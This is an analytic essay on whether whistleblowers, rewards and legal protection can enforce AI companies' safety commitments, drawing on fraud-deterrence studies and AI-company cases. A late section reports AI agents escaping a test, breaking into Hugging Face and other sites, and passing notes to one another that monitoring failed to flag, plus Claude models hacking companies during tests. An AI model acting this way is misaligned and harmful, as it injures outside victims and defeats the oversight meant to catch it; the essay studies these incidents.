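Grimes used the lowest of these rates to avoid overstating the risk of exposure. Even at that rate, a group that wants to keep its risk below 5% over ten years can have at most 1,257 members, and a faked moon landing would almost certainly have been exposed within four years.

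Grimes's published model contained a mathematical error: it applied a formula for a constant number of people to a shrinking group. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that one of its graphs therefore shows the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators die, although a leak cannot be undone. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. For a one-off event with conspirators aged 40 on average, the group size at which the risk passes 5% changed from about 650 people to about 1,328 (for exposure within ten years). The main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of people, and Robbins agrees that the error made little difference to them.

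The corrected version, which Grimes used again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still has a smaller oddity. Because φ can't exceed 1, no secret in the model has more than a 63% chance of coming out in its first year, even if the whole world knows it. The model therefore understates the risk of exposure for very large conspiracies, but the limit makes almost no difference for a group of a few dozen.

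The headcounts are a much bigger problem. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, most of whom can't have known about the programme, and Robbins calls all three numbers guesswork. Grimes chose large numbers to get a low leak rate. That is reasonable for showing that even trustworthy people can't keep a huge secret, but it makes the rate useless for a secret known to few people. In the FBI case, only 28 agents did the hair analysis behind the scandal. Counting only them instead of 500 people raises the leak rate from 0.0245% to 0.44% per person per year. For an AI company with fourteen witnesses to a breach, the yearly chance of exposure is then about 6% instead of 0.3%, and with Grimes's preferred rate it is 0.006%. The model's answers therefore differ a thousandfold, depending on who counts as knowing the secret.

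Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that all three secrets used for the estimate came out. Including secrets that have lasted would lower it. Grimes accepts that this may bias the leak rate upwards but argues that the inflated headcounts more than make up for it, which may be right but is impossible to check.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst worked for or with the organisations concerned and objected to what they found there. This is a fair criticism of a model of how conspirators behave, but it is fairly encouraging for the idea that employees can act as a check on AI companies, because the people most likely to expose a breach may be colleagues who discover it rather than the team that carried it out. A company can respond by limiting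 how many employees can see what other teams are doing.

The three cases also show that information can leak without exposing the wrongdoing, although the model counts any leak as exposure. Researchers openly published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, yet it continued for 25 years after penicillin had made it indefensible. Whitehurst's superiors at the FBI ignored the hundreds of letters he wrote them between 1992 and 1997. ECI's surveys would have counted him as having reported misconduct after the first letter.

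Finally, Grimes counts a conspiracy as a failure whenever it comes to light. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, replies that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. An AI company that skips an evaluation to release its model before a rival's may need to hide this for only a few months. Exposure after six years, as happened with PRISM and the FBI's forensic work, would come long after the breach had served its purpose.

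## Experiments: whether rewards and protection increase reporting and reduce wrongdoing

If fear keeps most witnesses quiet, money or legal protection might persuade more of them to speak. Employees expose more fraud in healthcare, where they can earn rewards, but healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the rewards are the reason. Better evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a court ruling or new law changes the incentives for some people and not others, and from laboratory games, in which researchers set the incentives themselves.

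### When courts raise the reward

In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied three appeals court rulings that made qui tam suits more lucrative. The 94 federal district courts are grouped into 12 circuits, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the district courts in its own circuit. In 1994, one appeals court limited the government's power to interfere when whistleblowers settle with companies. In 2002, another let whistleblowers claim more damages than they had first alleged, and in 2007 a third accepted penalties far larger than the damage. Each ruling raised the amount whistleblowers could expect only in the circuit where it applied.

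The data cover 5,138 suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. After a ruling, the courts it applied to received 6.9% more suits, compared with the trend elsewhere. The average court receives about three such suits a year, so the increase is roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. The Department of Justice also spent 36.5% longer investigating each suit, and the share of suits that ended in a settlement rose by 3%, which seems to mean percentage points. The researchers found no fall in suits elsewhere, which suggests that the increase did not come from whistleblowers moving their suits to the more generous courts, as they can sometimes do.

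The 6.9% is the effect of making an existing reward somewhat larger. Introducing a reward where there was none could have a much bigger effect. The rise in settlements also doesn't necessarily mean that the new suits were better, because the 1994 ruling directly changed how whistleblowers and companies could settle.

Extra suits may also do little to support a safety pact in the short run, because qui tam suits begin in secret. The law requires whistleblowers to keep quiet while the government investigates, usually for about two years, and a judge can throw out the case if they talk. The lawsuit then takes more than a year on average. The government learns of the wrongdoing at once, but rivals and customers may not hear of it until long after the AI company has released the model.

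### When losing a job costs less

Protection can increase reporting even without rewards. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied how employees responded as American states raised unemployment benefits at different times. Higher benefits reduce the income people lose when they are fired, including for complaining. When a state raised its benefits, employees there filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces with OSHA, which also handles retaliation complaints.

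The main weakness of this design is that states don't set benefits at random. A state may raise them when its economy is changing in ways that also affect safety or people's willingness to complain. The result also may not apply to AI companies, since a few hundred dollars a week means more to a warehouse worker than to a well-paid AI researcher, who mostly stands to lose salary, shares and the chance of working for another leading company.

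Still, under the volunteer's dilemma, reducing what witnesses lose by reporting could matter a lot when many people know about a breach. With fourteen witnesses, the chance of exposure rises from 53% to 78% if what each would lose by reporting falls from half to a quarter of what exposure is worth to them. A reward for whoever reports first could help even more, because it gives witnesses a reason to hurry instead of waiting for a colleague to report. The False Claims Act works this way, as it bars a suit that repeats an earlier one.

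### What whistleblowers lose and what they are likely to get

Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to the employees who sued. Court papers described how companies responded to 897 of them who had first complained internally. Companies ignored the complaint in 60% of these cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10%, and opened an investigation in only 6%. They fired 37% of the employees, and another 7% quit. Only about 20% reported no retaliation. These figures cover only employees who sued, and they leave out everyone whose complaint led the company to fix the problem.

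The later consequences look milder than the few named whistleblowers that Dyck and colleagues studied would suggest. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average gap before the next job was 1.1 years, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile.

The researchers compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues from the same company, using the median income of each person's neighbourhood as an estimate of their own income. Over the following ten years, this estimate was about 7% to 9% lower for whistleblowers, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. It would miss the loss of someone who earned less but stayed in the same house.

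Against this loss, Dey and colleagues set an expected reward of about $140,000:

18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000

At $6,500 a year, that would cover more than 20 years of lost income. But averages are misleading here. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) counts 3,269 healthcare suits, for which whistleblowers received $4.23 billion, or $1.3 million per suit. That is about nine times the other estimate, because a few very large cases account for much of the money. Only 35.7% of these suits recovered anything, so most people who sue get nothing. Those who win wait four years on average.

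An employee who can't afford to lose a salary might reasonably turn down a gamble like this, even if it pays well on average. It would also have to pay more to attract AI researchers. For someone who earns $500,000, an 8.6% loss is $43,000 a year, so $140,000 would cover only about three years of lost income.

### Whether companies commit less fraud

Rewards are useful to a safety pact mainly if they deter companies from breaching it. The best-known study of this effect looks at the reward programme that the SEC has run since 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC pays tipsters 10% to 30% of the money it collects if sanctions exceed $1 million (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

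The programme applied to all listed companies at almost the same time, so researchers couldn't compare companies with and without it. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) instead compares companies that the programme affected to different degrees. Before 2011, 17 states and the District of Columbia already had their own versions of the False Claims Act that covered financial fraud. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company that published false accounts, the company had arguably defrauded the state, and a whistleblower could sue for a reward. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for companies in which these pension funds held shares than for other companies.

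Berger and Lee measured fraud with the F-score, a formula that uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely the company is to be manipulating them. At the newly exposed companies, the score fell by 12% to 22% relative to companies that had already faced a state law. The state laws seem to have reduced the score by 11.5%, and by more where they offered whistleblowers more money. In an earlier dissertation, Lee estimated the effect of the state laws at 7%, so the estimate depends quite a bit on the method.

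Berger and Lee calculate that the programme prevents fraud at 1.9% of large companies (0.17 × 11.2%), using the middle of the 12% to 22% range and an earlier estimate that 11.2% of large companies commit fraud. This assumes that a 17% lower score means 17% less fraud. Scores might instead have been lower because companies made their accounts look more normal or became more cautious about judgments that were already legal. The two groups of companies may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores after 2011.

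A second study, by Wiedman and Zhu, doesn't use the F-score but still relies on indirect signs in the accounts, such as unusually high estimates of money that customers owe. It also found that the programme deterred aggressive reporting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). The post also describes research which found that companies that had lobbied about the programme before it started had weaker internal compliance systems than those that hadn't. Investors seem to have expected the programme to do more good than harm, since American shares rose relative to Canadian ones around the dates when the programme became more likely.

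Paying employees to report fraud could reduce it by as much as a sixth, which is surprising if they expose only about one fraud in 20. Managers may overestimate the chance of exposure. Alternatively, Berger and Lee suggest that honest managers start looking for fraud they don't know about, so that they can correct it before somebody reports it. Such searches wouldn't help a safety pact if the chief executive had ordered the breach.

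### After an accusation or a leak

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies that faced a whistleblower's allegation with similar companies that didn't. The accused companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively, and this lasted for at least two years after the year of the allegation. They were 317 listed companies whose employees complained to OSHA about retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*.

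But employees probably complain when misconduct is at its worst, and it might then have declined anyway, which would make the effect look too large. Some of the comparison companies may also have had whistleblowers who never went to OSHA, which would make the effect look too small. The study measures what happens after an employee complains, so it can't show whether the mere possibility of a whistleblower stops a company from starting misconduct.

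Leaks from banks in tax havens are closer to that, because they frightened people whose own secrets had not been exposed. In February 2008 it became public that Heinrich Kieber had passed on customer files from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein. *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017) reports that shares of Swiss banks with known links to tax evasion fell by 2.2% over four days, although the files came from a bank in another country. The banks most involved in tax evasion lost the most and those with no known ties to it lost nothing, so the financial crisis is unlikely to explain the fall.

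Deposits in tax havens also fell after the leak, by more than 10% compared with deposits elsewhere. Some owners may have declared their money, but if many instead moved it into property or another kind of account, the fall in deposits overstates the fall in tax evasion.

Later leaks had similar but smaller effects, according to Johannesen and Stolper. Presumably people learned from the first leak that a bank employee could expose them, and the later ones mostly confirmed it. Similarly, the first AI employee to prove a secret breach might change how all AI companies see the risk of exposure, even if the breach was minor.

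### Medicare fraud

Leder-Luis provides the most detailed estimate of how much wrongdoing whistleblowers prevent. The study examines four groups of successful qui tam suits involving Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65 and disabled people. For each group, Leder-Luis estimated how spending of the kind whistleblowers had called fraudulent would have changed without the lawsuits. For three groups, the estimate uses a weighted mix of other Medicare spending that had grown in a similar way, sometimes in different years. For the fourth, it uses hospitals in states where nobody had sued over the practice.

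The gap between estimated and actual spending over the next five years is the fraud that the suits prevented, after subtracting any rise in spending on substitutes:

| Alleged fraud | Settlements, $ million | Spending prevented, $ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to get extra payments for expensive patients | 923 | 17,460 | 18.9 |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | 600 | −42 | −0.1 |
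| Hospitals kept patients overnight for a spinal procedure that didn't require it | 214 | 281 | 1.3 |
| Hospitals admitted emergency patients who didn't need a bed | 172 | 1,221 | 7.1 |

In total, the suits prevented $18.9 billion of spending, ten times the settlements. But the first group accounts for 92% of the prevented spending. The others prevented about $1.5 billion, compared with settlements of just under $1 billion.

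The estimate for that group assumes that the extra payments would have kept growing at their earlier pace for five years. The payments had reached about $500 million a month by the time of the first lawsuit, and such growth tends to attract attention eventually. Medicare also changed the formula for these payments in 2004, so the new formula may explain some of the fall. If the lawsuits led to that change, they indirectly caused some of that fall too, but it is hard to say how much.

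The Botox lawsuits prevented nothing, probably because the regulator approved the drug for migraine about two months after the settlement, which turned what had been an offence into normal medical practice.

These four cases are among the largest successful ones and make up about 7% of healthcare settlements, so the ratios don't apply to the average suit. Leder-Luis also notes that the study measures the effect of particular lawsuits, not of having a reward law. On the other hand, it leaves out any other kinds of fraud the suits discouraged, and the public cost was low. Federal agencies spent less than $108.5 million on these cases in 2018, when whistleblowers recovered $2.1 billion.

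The main defendant in the first group was one hospital company, Tenet, but the extra payments fell by more than half nationwide. Exposing one company can evidently stop others from doing the same thing if they understand that they could be exposed too, which may matter for AI companies.

### How much the SEC pays

The SEC's recent figures show how irregular rewards are. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The figures for recent years are:

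| Fiscal year | Total awards, $ million | People or awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 600 | – |
| 2024 | 255 | 47 |
| 2025 | 60 | 48 |
| 2026 | 158 | 65 |

The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. They vary so much because of a few very large payments. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. By the end of that year, the SEC had paid out more than $2.2 billion since the programme began, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

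Very few tips earn a reward. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen, and paid 48 people. That is one person for every 560 tips, although most of those paid had sent their tips years earlier. In 2024, two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips, according to the SEC. A tip from an employee with documents about a large fraud surely has a much better chance than the average tip.

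Rewards also depend on how much the SEC collects from wrongdoers. In fiscal 2026 it brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, of which $235 million counted as already paid through another case (SEC, 2026). If whistleblowers' tips had led to all of the remaining $860 million, and the SEC had collected it all, it could have paid them at most $258 million, or 30%. Smoak thinks the agency has become stingier with awards, though it still supports the programme.

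### Cartels in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers can record everything participants do, so they know how much wrongdoing went undetected, which they rarely know in the field. Most of the relevant experiments are games about price fixing. The cartel in these games is comparable to a group of people inside an AI company who break a safety commitment together, since any of them could report the others.

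*Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2007) describes a one-round game, played for real money, in which three sellers compete for one market and the lowest price wins. The sellers can first agree to talk, which counts as forming an illegal cartel, and any of them can report it afterwards. Compared with ordinary fines, *leniency* (a lower fine for those who report) led to fewer cartels and lower prices. Adding a reward for reporting brought no further improvement, possibly because it made it attractive to join a cartel in order to report it.

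*Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008) used a longer game in which the same three sellers met for at least 20 rounds. In each round, the authorities had a 15% chance of finding a cartel, and they fined the members of any cartel they found a tenth of their revenue. Leniency again led to fewer cartels. Those that formed broke up sooner because their members undercut one another more often.

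Rewards did much better in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), an experiment in which pairs of players set prices over many rounds and could agree to fix them. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels, but the remaining ones charged higher prices, because players could report the cartel to punish a partner who broke the agreement, even though they had to pay a fine too. Leniency for players who reported deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. When players were rewarded for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

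*Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), a later paper by the same group, has perhaps the most useful result for a safety pact. When the first player to report escaped punishment, a high fine deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of finding one on their own, because the players feared each other. In the deterrence formulas, the detection probability p and the sanction S are separate, but here a higher S also raises p by giving each accomplice more reason to confess first.

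Players in these games are usually students who risk only small sums, and they don't have to keep working with friends who have turned against them. The games are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Players also take part in the breach they can report, while most employees only witness one.

### Whistleblowers in the laboratory

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) is closer to that situation. One player, the manager, can break the law in a way that benefits the firm and harms other players, who represent the public. Employees see the violation and can report it at a cost to themselves. The researchers varied whether employees received money for reporting and whether the public could express approval or disapproval.

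Money made employees clearly more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. The prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting when the public understood how much harm the fraud did, but when the public was less aware of the harm, employees reported less than if nobody had been watching. This is a problem for someone who wants to report a skipped AI safety test, since most people have little idea what such a test is for or how bad it is to skip one.

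Small rewards may be a mistake when employees already have strong moral reasons to speak. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, asked American employees how they would respond to various kinds of wrongdoing under different legal incentives. When employees found the wrongdoing deeply unethical, offering money was sometimes unnecessary and could be counterproductive. The study covered only imagined situations, but if the result holds for AI safety staff, a pact should either offer rewards large enough to replace a career's earnings or rely on protection alone.

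### Do rewards breed false claims?

Critics of rewards expect them to attract employees who exaggerate, make things up or hope for a quick settlement. American data offer some support for this. Fewer than 30% of the suits in the court papers that Dey and colleagues read ended in a settlement. Leder-Luis finds that around 75 healthcare suits have settled each year since 1995 while the total number of suits has kept growing, so the additional suits have mostly failed.

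But a suit can fail because a whistleblower who is right lacks proof or runs out of money, and a company may pay to get rid of a weak claim. The natural experiment is more informative because it shows what happened when only the reward changed. With larger rewards, a larger share of suits settled and the government dismissed suits more slowly. If larger rewards mostly attracted bad claims, the reverse should have happened. The 1994 ruling may explain some of the rise in settlements, but it is hard to see how it could have hidden a large number of worthless suits.

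Another worry is that employees who could earn a reward for reporting outside their company will stop reporting internally. In Iwasaki's (2025) model, this depends on the size of the reward. As the reward grows, internal reporting first becomes more common, plausibly because managers take internal warnings more seriously when the employee could report elsewhere. Beyond some point, it declines and eventually stops. Dey and colleagues found no decline in internal reporting after the three rulings, and their estimate rules out a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points. So American rewards don't seem to have passed the point where internal reporting declines, at least for the employees who ended up suing.

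Legal protection can also lead to false claims. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes an experiment in which an employer can break the law, an employee can report it, and a prosecutor decides whether to investigate. An unproductive employee has a reason to lie, because a protected whistleblower is hard to fire. When the law protected anyone who claimed to believe that the employer had done wrong, employees made more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Protecting only employees who had facts to support their claims reduced these problems.

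For example, suppose 10 of 100 companies are in breach. Employees truthfully report 4 of them, and employees at 2 innocent companies make false reports, so two reports in three are true. If making protection easier to get doubles the true reports to 8 but raises the false ones to 16, only one in three is true. An investigator with limited time may then stop looking into reports, and even the 8 true ones achieve nothing. Casey and Niblett similarly argue that a good reward system has to keep valuable information from getting lost among poor tips.

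The evidence suggests that rewards for reporting fraud do more good than harm. It is less clear that they would in safety pacts between AI companies, where a false report could lead rivals to abandon their own precautions. A pact that pays for reports therefore needs someone who can check them quickly and privately. Requiring hard evidence would also reduce false reports, but it would leave employees who witness a skipped test unprotected, because they rarely have such evidence.

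### Paying for reports of a broken AI commitment

The most important difference between these programmes and an AI safety commitment is the source of money for rewards. The SEC's programme and the False Claims Act both pay whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The White House accord has no fine, so there would be nothing to share. A company that broke it might lose billions of dollars in business and market value, but none of that would go to the employee who reported it.

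Under existing law, employees could still earn a reward for reporting some breaches. If an AI company told investors that it had run a safety test when it hadn't, it might have committed securities fraud, and the SEC could fine it. But a company can avoid this risk by describing its safety work vaguely, and a lawyer who worries about whistleblowers will advise it to do so.

A pact could instead pay rewards from a fund that the companies or a government set up in advance. Governments sometimes pay for information directly, as Germany did when it gave Kieber several million euros for the bank files. The fund would have to offer large rewards. An engineer who expects to lose $2 million in pay and shares by speaking up, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the fund will accept the evidence, would need a reward of at least $4 million to break even on average, and more if they dislike risk. That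 is still small compared with the gains from a breach that puts a company ahead in the AI race.

Leniency would be harder to copy. It works on accomplices because they face punishment, but an engineer who helps to skip a voluntary test has broken no law. Companies could create a similar punishment by agreeing never to hire anyone who took part in a breach, except the first person to report it. That might frighten accomplices more than a fine would, although antitrust lawyers would probably object to an agreement between rivals about whom to hire.

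## Cases at AI companies: who revealed broken safety promises, and how soon

Only a handful of alleged breaches of safety promises at AI companies have become public in enough detail to establish what the company had promised, who revealed them and how long that took. Most concern OpenAI, which may have broken more promises than its rivals, made more specific ones, or employed more people willing to talk.

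### The computing power promised to safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

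Conditions for exposure were close to ideal, because the promise was public and the team's roughly 25 members could compare what OpenAI had announced with what they received. Even so, the story came out only as the team was breaking up. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's article appeared four days later. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, so exposure came too late to get the team more chips.

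The sources feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. People who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or else lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed these terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never enforced them. OpenAI said it would drop them, which was a more concrete result than any that followed the report about computing power.

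It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had ever defined how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a later New Yorker article in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, much of it on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes this account. If the figures are right, the team got much less than an even 5% a year, but its share fits the schedule that left most of the computing power to the fourth year.

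OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but in a letter later in 2024 it offered a different defence, saying it had promised the computing power to AI safety in general and not to this team. Neither defence fits well with the report that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told Leike the commitment had never been realistic. Still, an outsider would have had trouble saying exactly when OpenAI broke its promise. A promise of a specific number of chips each quarter would have left much less room for argument.

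### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the board reviewed GPT-4. In 2022, before GPT-4 was released, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance team, alleged that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. He had heard this from others at OpenAI, some of whom believed that the Indian version contained GPT-4.

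An Indian user had already complained publicly about the chatbot's behaviour on 23 November 2022, as Fortune (2023) reported after an American journalist had a similar experience. But users couldn't know which model they were talking to, or that a board was supposed to have approved it. Microsoft's explanation at the time, printed by Semafor, was that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, which gave people little reason to suspect GPT-4.

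An OpenAI director learned of the breach within weeks of the user's complaint, 18 months before the public did. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, an employee took the director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting in December 2022 and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. The employee's question did not inform rivals or customers, and the White House accord has the same weakness because its reports also go no further than the board.

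Kokotajlo said that after the safety board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely. By June 2024 the public had been using GPT-4 for more than a year, so it was too late to prevent the release.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first said that the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that they had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Until then, readers had only a former employee's second-hand account and Microsoft's denial to go on. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the complaint was baseless, so even an accurate disclosure can do little damage if the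 employee has no documents to support it.

More encouragingly, the people who objected to Microsoft's test worked for OpenAI. If companies review each other's models, each company's staff can see some of what the other does without depending on it for their salaries. OpenAI's staff weren't fully independent of Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in their employer, but direct rivals would have fewer such ties.

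Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement so that he could speak freely, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI didn't take the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that at the time.

### Incidents with victims outside the company

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. Other incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites then came to light. OpenAI kept quiet about at least one of these for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch also quotes a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing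 to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. Altman conceded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked" on disclosure.

Koch wrote this opinion piece with two other advocates for AI whistleblowers, so it presents the case against OpenAI. But the order of the announcements is easy to check, and Altman more or less accepted the criticism in his answer.

These incidents differ from a breach such as a skipped evaluation, because OpenAI's managers presumably didn't want its agents to attack anyone, and it is unclear whether they had promised to disclose such attacks by any deadline. But the incidents do show how much having a victim helps bring wrongdoing to light. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and a strong reason to investigate, whereas a skipped evaluation has no victim at first. Some of OpenAI's staff presumably knew about the incident that the company kept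 quiet for weeks, but outsiders revealed it first.

They also expose a weakness in relying on employees as a check, because employees can report only what they know. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Investigators later relied on AI to go through what the agents had written, but Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called such tools "super, super unreliable". The many-witness formula doesn't help if there are no witnesses, and this could happen more often as agents take over work that people used to do.

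Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July, about ten days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. It said its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Anthropic may have wanted to disclose the hacks before a victim did, or OpenAI's trouble may have prompted it to check its own tests. Either way, OpenAI's exposure seems to have made Anthropic's disclosure more likely.

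### Evaluators with access inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has employee-like access to an AI company. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have such access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

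OpenAI (2026) described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In November 2026, METR, an evaluator with inside access, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days after METR published that estimate, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based that conclusion on what it expected from future models, so METR's work may not have been the reason.

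Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and estimating how fast research is accelerating is partly a matter of judgment. But this kind of error resembles a misreported test result. METR could see both the internal data and the published report, had permission to publish, and corrected the report within about three months.

METR's published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable, but rivals have to trust METR for much of the finding.

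Unlike an employee, an embedded evaluator doesn't risk a career and shares by criticising the company, but the evaluator's organisation risks losing its access, which the company grants voluntarily. The agreed scope of the evaluation may be a bigger limit. A company that planned to exceed a cap on training runs could give evaluators every test result they asked for but withhold the records of how its computers were used. If it needed to hide the breach for only a few months, it could also use its power to ask evaluators to delay publication.

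### How soon the public found out

The five cases with usable dates compare as follows:

| Case | Who revealed it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety research | Anonymous insiders, through a reporter | 10 months after the promise |
| GPT-4 test in India | Former employee, through a reporter | At least 18 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The victim | Less than a month |
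| Incident that OpenAI kept quiet | Outside investigators | Weeks |
| Understatement in Anthropic's risk report | METR | About 3 months |

Insiders revealed two of the five cases, or 40%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the employee share runs from about 5% to 85%, and even that assumes the five are a random sample of exposed cases, which they aren't. The share also depends on which cases are included. Counting Anthropic's own disclosure, for example, lowers it to a third.

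The two insider cases took much longer to come out than the rest, but this doesn't mean that employees are slower than outsiders. Outsiders revealed incidents they could see, and METR was being given the data. Insiders revealed what no one else was likely to find, and those cases might still be secret without them.

The two cases are also not fully independent evidence, because they came out two weeks apart at the same company, just after several safety researchers had resigned and Vox had exposed the exit agreements. Leike and Kokotajlo both spoke after leaving. The chance that an insider talks may therefore be low in most months and jump when respected colleagues leave, whereas the deterrence formulas assume a constant hazard rate. A company could keep that chance low by keeping its safety staff content, or by making it expensive for them to speak after they leave.

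The table can't show how likely a breach is to be revealed, because it leaves out breaches that stayed hidden. For the same reason, it probably understates how long breaches usually take to come out.

### Warnings that don't identify a breach

Employees of AI companies speak out quite often, but usually in general terms. The group that Kokotajlo helped organise in June 2024 included nine current and former OpenAI employees, and one current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed its open letter. Its members accused OpenAI of a reckless culture and asked companies to stop using agreements that keep staff quiet. The test in India was the only specific case they described of a company secretly breaking a promise.

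In February 2026, researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public statements about the risks (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

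Robinson was in charge of safety reports, and so was one of the few people who could tell whether a published result matched the real one. But a company with a broken culture can still publish accurate reports, and a regulator can't tell from the word "broken" which document to ask for.

Such warnings can hurt a company, but they do little to deter a breach. A penalty deters only if the company can avoid it by keeping its promise. If safety researchers resign in protest at a company's general direction, the company loses staff and reputation whether or not it skipped an evaluation, so the resignations give it no additional reason to run one. A warning can still lead to a more specific exposure. When Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", he also mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a reporter could check.

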